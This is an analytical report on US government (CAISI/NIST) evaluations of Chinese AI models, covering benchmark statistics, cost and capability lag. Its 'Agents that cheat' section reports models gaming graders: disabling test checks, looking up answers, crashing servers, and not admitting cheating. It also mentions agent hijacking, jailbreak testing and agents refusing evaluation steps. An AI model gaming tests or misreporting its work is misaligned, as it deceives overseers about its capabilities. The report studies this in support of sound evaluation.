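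ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recalls a prediction by Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, that censored models were unlikely to approach the level of ChatGPT. R1 soon approached that level anyway. Most people who want help with programming never ask about Tiananmen, so they have little reason to notice the censorship.

### The comparison with Huawei

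Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that CAISI had confirmed long-standing warnings that Chinese models were easier to subvert, more likely to push the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and spreading fast. "It's like Huawei on steroids," he said. Huawei is a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment that the United States has treated as a spying risk.

Kaushik's three claims accurately summarize what CAISI found about DeepSeek, but Kimi's English score and few downloads show that they don't fit every Chinese model. The comparison with Huawei is weaker. A network operator depends on its supplier for repairs and updates for many years, which gives the supplier continuing access, while someone who has downloaded DeepSeek's weights can use them without further contact with DeepSeek.

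Hartford is right that NIST reported no evidence of spying or backdoors in the weights, though tests like these could miss a well-hidden trigger. He invites doubters to run the model on their own computer, monitor the network, and see that it sends nothing. This is a good test for a chatbot that can only write text, but a poor one for an agent with access to email and the web. Even when the model runs on a company's own machines, a hijacked agent can send data to whoever planted the instructions, who might have no connection with DeepSeek or China.

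## Late 2025 to spring 2026: guidance on running and analyzing evaluations

The first task Lutnick gave CAISI was to write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems. Between December 2025 and March 2026, CAISI published four pieces of work on testing models and monitoring them after release. They are meant for anyone who evaluates AI. Readers can also use them to check CAISI's own reports on PRC models, because the scores for DeepSeek and Kimi depended partly on CAISI's choices of tools, budgets and rules.

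### The draft guidance and its international version

On January 30, 2026, CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. In an automated evaluation, software, often another language model, grades the answers. The practices are voluntary and cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. CAISI took comments until March 31, but NIST's list of the center's releases showed no final version by December 2026.

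CAISI also works on evaluation guidance with other governments. In November 2024 it founded a network of government testing bodies, which now has ten members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. CAISI hosted them in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 they published a list of practices they agreed on, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In July the network, called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published fuller guidance that builds on the American draft, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

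In 2025, Oduro doubted that this cooperation could survive a mandate to dominate other countries. It has survived, but the network dropped "safety" from its name, and NIST now says CAISI participates partly to "counter authoritarian influence".

The International Network took three principles from the draft: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and the cost should be reasonable. These principles can conflict. Evaluators should always grade different models in the same way, but giving every model the same prompt can hide what some of them can do. To measure a model's full ability, evaluators have to search for the prompt and settings that suit it.

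This search can lead to what the network calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. If an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, luck alone will raise the score. The network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompt, and 20–30% that the evaluator doesn't look at until the final test. The drawback is that only 40 to 60 questions of a 200-question benchmark would count toward the final score.

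The network's July document does not cover red-teaming of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results. It refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents and for studies of human uplift, on which CAISI issued separate draft guidance in late 2026. The document is therefore much more useful for checking CAISI's science and mathematics scores than for checking its findings on hijacking and jailbreaks.

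### What an error bar covers

In February 2026 CAISI and another NIST laboratory published NIST AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark results. It mainly distinguishes two kinds of accuracy, according to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions that the benchmark represents. The two estimates are often nearly the same, but they have different amounts of uncertainty.

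Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions. A model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of the other 100, so its expected score is 60%.

If only these 200 questions matter, the score is uncertain only because the model answers inconsistently. The variance of a single answer is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That is 0.09 for the easier questions and 0.21 for the harder ones, or 0.15 on average. If the questions are a sample, the evaluator might also have drawn an unusually easy or hard set. The chances of success lie 0.3 above or below the average, which adds a variance of 0.3² = 0.09 between questions. With k attempts per question, the standard errors are:

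- benchmark accuracy: √(0.15 / 200k)
- generalized accuracy: √((0.09 + 0.15/k) / 200)

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score.

| Attempts per question | Margin for these 200 questions (points) | Margin for the wider class (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.4 | ±6.8 |
| 10 | ±1.7 | ±4.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.2 |

Repeating the test can eliminate the uncertainty about the fixed benchmark, but it can't reduce the margin for the wider class below 4.2 points. Reducing it further requires more questions, and halving the margin takes four times as many.

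Suppose a second model scores 64% after ten attempts per question. It is clearly better on this benchmark, because its four-point lead is more than three times the standard error of the difference. For the wider class of questions, the lead is only about 1.2 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise, because both models answered the same questions and some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Even so, NIST warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

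Many evaluators calculate the error bar by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. In the example, this gives ±6.8 points with one attempt per question. NIST says this is valid for the wider class of questions but too wide for the fixed benchmark. CAISI usually cares about the wider class, not the 40 particular puzzles in Cybench. But the formula assumes that the questions are a random sample, whereas benchmark writers choose them. If they favor one kind of flaw in a hacking benchmark, the error bar won't account for that bias.

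NIST also demonstrated a method called generalized linear mixed models, using results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, much like Item Response Theory, which CAISI later used to measure China's lag. Generalized linear mixed models usually give narrower error bars but rely on more assumptions about the data. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, which can reveal faults in the benchmark. On the science benchmark GPQA, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models.

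The method can also distinguish between kinds of failure. The models averaged about 83% both on a set of word problems about tables and on a set of logic problems, but their results on a given logic problem varied more from one attempt to the next. Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer would therefore probably help more with the logic problems. Consistency matters even more for agents, which may take actions that nobody can undo. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings to CAISI on how reliable agents are.

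### Agents that cheat

In late 2025, CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating, which NIST defines as solving a task in a way that defeats the purpose of the measurement. A model can cheat in this sense without breaking a rule it was given. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that CAISI had not told models that they couldn't look up solutions to Cybench puzzles.

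CAISI distinguished solution contamination, where the model gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, where it passes the scoring software's checks without doing the task.

| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of attempts solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the web for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code, with the problem fixed | 0.1% |
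| SWE-Bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

CAISI had language models review the records because there were too many for people to read, as it explains in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three models read each record along with the intended solution and a list of known tricks, and rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were that the agent had cheated. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people then checked every case of successful cheating. This check removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the models missed, so the percentages are lower bounds.

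The averages are low partly because few models cheated successfully. According to CAISI, all five cases of gaming the tests on SWE-Bench Verified came from one OpenAI model, o4-mini. That is 1% of its 498 tasks, five times the average. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model CAISI checked, including DeepSeek's, tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right.

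The rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier. According to CyberScoop, the British AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that all the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models it had tested for cheating in hacking challenges had tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked.

### How cheating distorts a comparison

CVE-Bench was the most vulnerable. In one task, the agent had to use a known software flaw to make a server stop responding. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead sent a continuous stream of random data until the server failed, and the scoring software counted this as a success. This doesn't show that the model can exploit a flaw, even though the result might satisfy a real attacker.

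The percentages understate the possible effect on a comparison, because CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, each worth 6.7 percentage points. CAISI singled out three tasks where several models had found loopholes. Anthropic's Opus 4, which had led DeepSeek's V3.1 by 30 points on the benchmark, was among the models that cheated successfully. If Opus 4 had cheated on those three tasks in every attempt and V3.1 never had, cheating would account for 20 of the 30 points. The real effect was probably much smaller, because GPT-5 scored within about a point of Opus 4 and CAISI did not name it among the models that had cheated on this benchmark.

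CAISI's version of CVE-Bench is also not public. It combines some of the public tasks with private ones, so outsiders can repeat the comparison between American and DeepSeek models on Cybench but only part of it on CVE-Bench. This strengthens Hartford's complaint about private benchmarks, because the second-largest gap between GPT-5 and V3.1 was on CVE-Bench.

CAISI warned in *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* that loopholes also penalize models that stick to the intent of their instructions. All the models it named as successful cheats were American, so correcting for cheating would probably narrow the American lead a little. CAISI deserves credit for publishing this two months after Lutnick announced that American AI "dominates".

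CAISI changed its tests as a result. It now runs coding evaluations fully offline, and in hacking evaluations it lets agents install software but visit only approved websites. Its old CVE-Bench prompt included the warning "you will fail the interview" for models that looked up exploits. Under the new prompt, the model may download the target's source code, as a human researcher would, but may not use generic attacks that overwhelm the server.

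Test records can also show that a score is too low. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide with authors from CAISI and its British counterpart, describes a hacking evaluation with unexpectedly poor results. Some of the records showed that agents had declined important steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals because models phrase them in different ways. Refusals could also affect CAISI's capability scores, because CAISI leaves trained refusals in place when it compares American and Chinese models.

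### Monitoring after release

Even a perfect benchmark can't show how a model will behave once millions of people use it. CAISI addressed this problem in NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (March 2026). The report draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Four of its eight authors had left NIST by the time it appeared.

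Rao and colleagues divided monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended;
- operations: whether the service stays available and consistent;
- human factors: whether people understand the system and get good results from it;
- security: whether attackers can exploit or misuse it;
- compliance: whether it follows laws and standards;
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing", a phrase from the Action Plan.

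Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to summarize patients' notes. If the system starts leaving out allergies after an update, that is a failure of functionality. If the summaries are accurate but doctors stop reading the original notes, that is a problem of human factors, which a benchmark of summaries would not detect. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may be a sign, according to the paper, that researchers have neglected the subject.

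The report mainly lists unsolved problems and offers little practical instruction. Participants complained that it was often unclear what to monitor, and one did not know where to report a model's bad behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Developers may not know how customers use their models, and customers can't see inside the models they buy. Detailed records would help both groups but may contain private information.

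Open weights make some of this harder. When a company runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers, Z.ai can't see what the model does there, so the company has to do all the monitoring itself. The company can learn about weaknesses in advance from CAISI's evaluations of PRC models, but those evaluations can't replace monitoring.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

Agents need shared technical rules as well as tests. If an agent asks a bank to transfer money, the bank needs to know whose agent it is, what the owner has authorized, and whether an attacker planted the request. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the program CAISI launched on February 17, 2026, to work on such questions.

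NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a program with three parts. First, NIST is to help industry write standards and to maintain American leadership in international standards bodies. Second, it is to work with the National Science Foundation to encourage open protocols, the common formats that let agents and online services work together. Third, it is to study how agents prove their identity and to develop security tests that help buyers compare products.

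This fits CAISI's mandate, since Lutnick had told it to help industry with voluntary standards. The security research also addresses a problem that CAISI had measured in DeepSeek's models. But proof of identity alone would not stop agent hijacking, because a hijacked agent still has its owner's permissions. If it asked a bank for a transfer, the bank would see a properly identified agent.

The early work consisted mainly of requests for comments and sessions where companies could describe obstacles to using AI. NIST promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead", but as of December 2026 its list of the center's releases included no agent standard. The absence of one is only weak evidence that the program has stalled, because standards bodies often take years to agree and other parts of NIST may have published related work.

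### CAISI's reports and its own advice

CAISI's reports on PRC models became more informative after the guidance came out. The Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, published before the draft guidance, referred readers to the DeepSeek report for most of its methods.

| Practice | Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of benchmark scores | Not given | Given only for the overall score | Given for nearly every score |
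| Check against the developer's own scores | Not mentioned | One benchmark | Two benchmarks |
| Whether safeguards were on | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Explained for each kind of test |

In its V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI said it had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, an important protection against picking tests that Chinese models fail. But the score table had no error bars, so readers could not tell which differences were meaningful. On GPQA, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. Two months later, CAISI gave V4 Pro's score as 90.4% with a standard error of 2.1 points, so the one-point gap meant very little.

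The error bars in the GLM-5.2 report have a separate flaw, which NIST AI 800-3 helps to explain. GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% on PUMaC 2024, a mathematics benchmark with 55 problems, and CAISI put the standard error at 1.4 points. These figures fit 210 correct answers out of 220, or four attempts at each problem, if the standard error was calculated as though every attempt were a separate problem. The other models' figures on this benchmark fit the same pattern.

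If CAISI did calculate the error this way, 1.4 points is too large for the fixed benchmark, unless every problem was equally hard for the model, and generally too small for the wider class of problems. If the model had missed the same problems every time, four attempts would have given no more information than one, and the standard error for the wider class would be 2.8 points. The correct value for the wider class is between 1.4 and 2.8, depending on how consistently the model missed the same problems.

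This hardly matters for the mathematics test PUMaC, on which all the models scored above 95%, but it matters more for ExploitBench, which tests how far models can get in exploiting 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, with a standard error of only 0.9 points. If the 41 flaws are treated as a sample of browser flaws in general, an error that small requires the model's scores on individual flaws to vary by only about 6 points, roughly one of the 16 steps that CAISI checked for each flaw. A more plausible variation of 20 points would give a standard error of about 3. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was behind would still hold, because its 17-point gap with Opus 4.8 would be almost four times the standard error of the difference. The gap of under three points between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

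CAISI followed the advice on separate data in its hijacking test of GLM-5.2, choosing the best attack against each model on one set of scenarios and measuring the success rate on another. It does not mention using separate data in its description of the jailbreak test for hacking requests. In that test, CAISI selected the most effective of 30 jailbreaks for each model. If it used the same 30 requests for the selection and the final score, the reported compliance rates are probably a little too high for every model.

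CAISI's descriptions of its scores also need more care. In May it described V4 Pro's 74% on SWE-Bench Verified as the percentage of tasks solved. In July it reported 73.6%, evidently the same result, as the percentage of test cases passed. A model that passed nine out of ten test cases on every task would score 0% under the first definition and 90% under the second.

CAISI reproduced the GPQA scores reported by DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Z.ai's score on a mathematics test, to check that it was running the models properly. The international network recommends this check, which makes a serious server fault unlikely. It is weaker evidence that the agent tasks were run properly, because answering a science question doesn't involve the tools, step-by-step software or long budgets that affect a hacking score.

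CAISI has been least forthcoming with its test records. It advised other evaluators to share transcripts, or at least a representative subset, and to explain how they had checked for cheating. Neither its V4 Pro evaluation nor its Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation includes transcripts or mentions such a check. The Kimi evaluation left these out even though it appeared in the same month as the work on cheating and repeated the CVE-Bench score for Opus 4. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally release their records, with controlled access where necessary. CAISI could release its records of PRC models on public benchmarks without exposing private questions or an American company's secrets.

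## May 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on April 23, 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. CAISI published its evaluation on May 1 and put the model about eight months behind the best American models then publicly available. The length of the lag matters to the government because the White House had argued in its Action Plan that the risks of American models preview what adversaries will soon have. Eight months would be far more notice than the three months the House committee estimated in 2025.

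DeepSeek itself estimated a shorter lag, writing in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that V4 Pro's reasoning "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". ChinaTalk's writers thought the model felt further behind than that.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. The table gives percentage scores, followed by the overall score that CAISI calculated for each model.

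| Benchmark | Task | Access | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Public | 32 (estimated) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | Public | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Rewriting tools in another programming language | Private | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | Public | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
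| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Public | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46 | No result | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | Public | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | Public | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | Public | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| Overall score | | | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

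### How CAISI calculated the overall score

CAISI adapted Item Response Theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It approaches 100% for much easier tasks and 0% for much harder ones. Statisticians call this the one-parameter version because it distinguishes tasks only by difficulty.

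CAISI estimated the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit a table of results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks, since neither can be observed directly. The models did not all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If one model was tested only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones, a third model tested on both would put them on a common scale.

Under this formula, a model's odds of success on a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out the difficulty, so the ratio is the same on every task. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds, as in the Elo ratings used in chess. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so the 800 has no meaning by itself.

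GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 has odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance of success. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro and has a 76% chance on the same task. GPT-5.4 mini is 51 points behind V4 Pro and has a 43% chance.

The same 460-point gap can mean a large or small difference in success rates, depending on how hard the task is. GPT-5.5 has a 43% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 5% chance of solving, and a 99.6% chance where V4 Pro's is 95%.

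Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so average scores understate the gap between two models on tasks of medium difficulty. If V4 Pro had chances of 2%, 50% and 98% of solving three tasks, GPT-5.5 would have chances of about 22%, 93% and 99.9%. Their averages would be 50% and 72%, a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 43 points on the middle task, although both gaps come from the same difference in ability.

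CAISI's margins of error at 95% confidence are 28 points each for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 and 46 for GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5's lead is therefore far too large to be due to chance. V4 Pro's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini is slightly smaller than the combined margin of 54, so either model could be better.

### From points to months

An evaluator turns a score into a lag by counting the months since American models first reached that score. CAISI wrote that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on August 7, 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro came out.

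CAISI also fitted straight lines through the scores of successive American and Chinese leaders, and found that the American line tended to be roughly eight months ahead. It did not give GPT-5's score, but the pace can be roughly estimated by assuming that GPT-5 is also at about 800. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, the same day as V4 Pro. American models would then have gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that pace, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals only about half a month in each direction.

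That half month covers only the uncertainty from this set of tests and this formula. The choice of tests matters much more. If V4 Pro had matched Opus 4.6, released in early February, directly comparing release dates would have put it only two and a half months behind. CAISI gave no margin of error for the eight-month lag.

### Three benchmarks with half the weight

CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and divided each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. This stops a domain from dominating the score just because it has many benchmarks, but it gives a lot of influence to a benchmark that is the only one in its domain.

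If CAISI applied these weights to the nine benchmarks in the table, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each counted for 20% of V4 Pro's score, PortBench for 10%, and each mathematics test for less than 7%. Brand and Lambert (2026), who write about open models for the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that V4 Pro did worst on the three benchmarks that made up half its score.

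With all five domains weighted equally, V4 Pro averages 63%, Opus 4.6 71% and GPT-5.5 83%. Without the three benchmarks, the averages rise to 84%, 85% and 89%, which would put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and reduce the lag to two or three months.

CAISI still had reason to include the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst, because they best distinguish today's models. Every model in the table scored at least 90% on all the mathematics tests, so those tests can hardly separate strong models. In the one-parameter formula, the information that a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of solving the task. That is 0.25 for a task that the model solves half the time and 0.04 for one that it solves 96% of the time. But the estimate depends so heavily on these three benchmarks that it is reliable only if they are sound.

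### Why CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed

CAISI wrote that, according to DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. DeepSeek's own conclusions were more modest: better reasoning than GPT-5.2, slightly worse reasoning than GPT-5.4, and performance as an agent approaching that of Opus 4.5, which was five months old. The actual disagreement was between CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months.

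CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. The test gives an AI agent a command-line tool, a program that users run by typing commands, and the agent must rewrite it in another programming language so that it works the same way. CAISI then runs hidden tests on the new version and reports the share it passes. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, although they were only seven points apart on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test.

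Contamination could explain this. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which may well have included solutions to public benchmarks.

GPT-5.4 mini's scores count against this explanation. That American model scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, a drop of 32 points, while V4 Pro dropped 30 points. If DeepSeek had trained on the answers and OpenAI had not, V4 Pro should have dropped much further than an American model of similar ability. Both companies' training data may contain solutions, but a simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and weaker models lose more on hard tasks. V4 Pro was also far behind GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public benchmark.

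The choice of benchmarks explains more of the disagreement. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA score, so the two agreed on how well V4 Pro performed on that test but differed on which tests to count. DeepSeek did not report results on PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond or the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2, and it could not have run PortBench. Developers also have a reason to feature the tests on which their models do well.

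CAISI answers the same suspicion by saying that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, but it published no dated list that would let outsiders confirm this. CAISI also knew from 2025 that DeepSeek's models were relatively weak at hacking, so it could have predicted that testing hacking would lower V4 Pro's score. Hacking belongs in the set anyway, because Lutnick had named cybersecurity first among the risks to test. CAISI did use the results to choose what to show in one chart, which compares DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks with those from CAISI's own set on which V4 Pro lagged. Readers who saw only that chart would think the disagreement was larger than it is.

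The test setup is the hardest explanation to judge. For agent tasks, CAISI used simple agent software with a fixed budget in weighted tokens. Brand and Lambert object that developers train their models with fuller software, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and that a fair comparison would give each model the software and prompts that suit it. They cite Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which was moved from one programming language to another with a million lines of changes, even though tests with simple setups suggest that current models can't do such work.

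The Bun example shows that simple setups can understate a model's ability, but not whether they understate Chinese models more than American ones. GPT-5.5 may depend on its usual software as much as V4 Pro does. Agent software also can't explain the whole gap, because V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, which is a reasoning test. CAISI could settle the question for PortBench by running each model with several agent programs and comparing the models' best results.

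### The cost result

CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that passed CAISI's filters for performance and price. The comparison looks fair because the two models' overall scores are close.

V4 Pro costs $1.74 per million tokens for new input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output. GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50, so V4 Pro is more expensive for new input but cheaper for output and cached input.

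If both models read 500,000 new tokens once and write 20,000, V4 Pro costs 94 cents and GPT-5.4 mini costs 47 cents. In a longer task, they might reread those 500,000 tokens until the total read reaches 10 million, and write 100,000. V4 Pro then costs $1.36 and GPT-5.4 mini costs $1.54.

CAISI's cost comparison leaves out PortBench, because the method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run. These are two of the benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst. It is hard to guess how leaving them out affected the cost results, because CAISI counts only tasks that both models solve.

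In 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones. In May 2026 CAISI reported the opposite under the heading "DeepSeek V4 Costs Less Than Other Models Of Similar Capability", which is good evidence that its staff could report findings that favored a Chinese company. Like the 2025 claim, the heading is too broad, because CAISI again compared only two models.

### One ability for many skills

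Under the one-parameter formula, a more able model has a better chance on every task. V4 Pro's results do not fit this well. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher overall, but V4 Pro beat it on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. The leads were only one to five percentage points, so some may be luck. Together with V4 Pro's 14-point deficit in hacking, they suggest that the two models have different strengths. A single score of 800 probably makes V4 Pro look worse at mathematics and better at hacking than it is.

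CAISI chose the formula for its "simplicity and strong predictive performance", but did not publish the test of its predictions. It could withhold some of the results, predict them from the rest, and report the errors for American and Chinese models separately. A persistent error for Chinese models would show that one number does not describe them well. In July, CAISI partly addressed this by fitting a separate scale for hacking. According to CAISI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026 on that scale and one from December 2025 in overall ability.

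Another weakness of V4 Pro's hacking score is that CAISI ran only some of the 285 puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the formula to fill in the rest. Roughly, the formula estimates each puzzle's difficulty from other models' results and V4 Pro's ability from its results on the subset, then calculates its chance of solving each remaining puzzle. The estimate can be quite accurate if the subset is large and varied, but CAISI did not say how many puzzles it ran. The formula will also miss any unusual strengths or weaknesses V4 Pro has on the remaining puzzles.

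Even if V4 Pro's true score were 46%, the same as Opus 4.6's, its average across the five domains would rise by about three percentage points and still be about five points below Opus 4.6's. Two months later, CAISI was still reporting the estimated 32% without a margin of error.

### Private tests

Outsiders cannot check PortBench, and CAISI has described it only briefly. The July report added the scoring rule and margins of error, but not the number of tools or the languages. V4 Pro scored 43.8% on PortBench, with a standard error of 5.4 points. Even if each attempt passed either every test or none, which would make scores vary the most, an error of that size would imply fewer than 90 independent attempts, so the test is fairly small. The 34-point gap with GPT-5.5 is still almost six times the standard error of the difference, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

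The PortBench tasks may also have been less private in tests of American models. In July, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the American ones through cloud services. If it did the same in May, the tasks left its control only when it tested American models. There is no evidence that an American developer has trained on them. CAISI could remove the doubt by holding back some tasks and later checking whether the American lead is the same on those.

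The eight-month figure depends less on secret benchmarks than the objection suggests. PortBench counted for perhaps a tenth of the estimate. The ARC Prize Foundation owns ARC-AGI-2 and can run its own tests, although CAISI's way of averaging the scores differs from the foundation's official method. Anyone can run the other seven benchmarks, including CTF-Archive-Diamond, on V4 Pro's weights. CAISI could publish a second lag calculated only from public benchmarks, so readers could see how much the private ones affect the result.

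### A straight line through uneven progress

Scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so a trend line and a direct comparison can give different lags. By the rough calculation above, the American trend line reaches 999, Opus 4.6's score, in late November 2025, but Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A Chinese model that matched that score on April 23 would be two and a half months behind Opus 4.6 but almost five months behind the trend line. For V4 Pro, the trend line and the comparison with GPT-5 both give about eight months, so the choice of method has little effect on the headline estimate.

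A straight line also hides any change in the rate of progress. In July, CAISI explained that it fitted its lines only to leading models from OpenAI's o1 onward, when they began to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, supports that choice. Its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with six for models that don't reason this way.

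Brand and Lambert read CAISI's chart as showing a growing gap, but CAISI's next overall result showed a smaller one. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026, to be similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. But GLM-5.2 was hardly better than V4 Pro on the benchmarks used for both models. It scored seven points higher on CTF-Archive-Diamond and was within about two points on the other seven benchmarks. The set no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's three weak tests. Part of the drop from eight months to six may therefore come from the change of tests.

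### Other estimates of the gap

For each day, Epoch AI measures how long it had been since the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model of that day, treating scores within one point as equal. By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch's index also uses IRT, but it gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, so some benchmarks can separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others.

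A later analysis from Epoch AI found that since January 2026 open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese and American models, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American models are closed. The margin of error for a single model is wide. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out three days before V4 Pro, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes GPT-5, at 150.0, and GPT-5.5, at 158.2.

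The estimated lag can depend more on the choice of index than on any detail of the method. CAISI tested only Kimi K3's hacking ability, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated the model's overall lag. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index and about five months behind on Epoch's, where its score was preliminary. scaling01 preferred Epoch's index because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's, which scaling01 thought was a better measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability.

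| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and public American models | About 8 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 Pro's reasoning and the frontier | 3–6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| scaling01, Epoch's index | Kimi K3 and American models | 4.4–5.3 |
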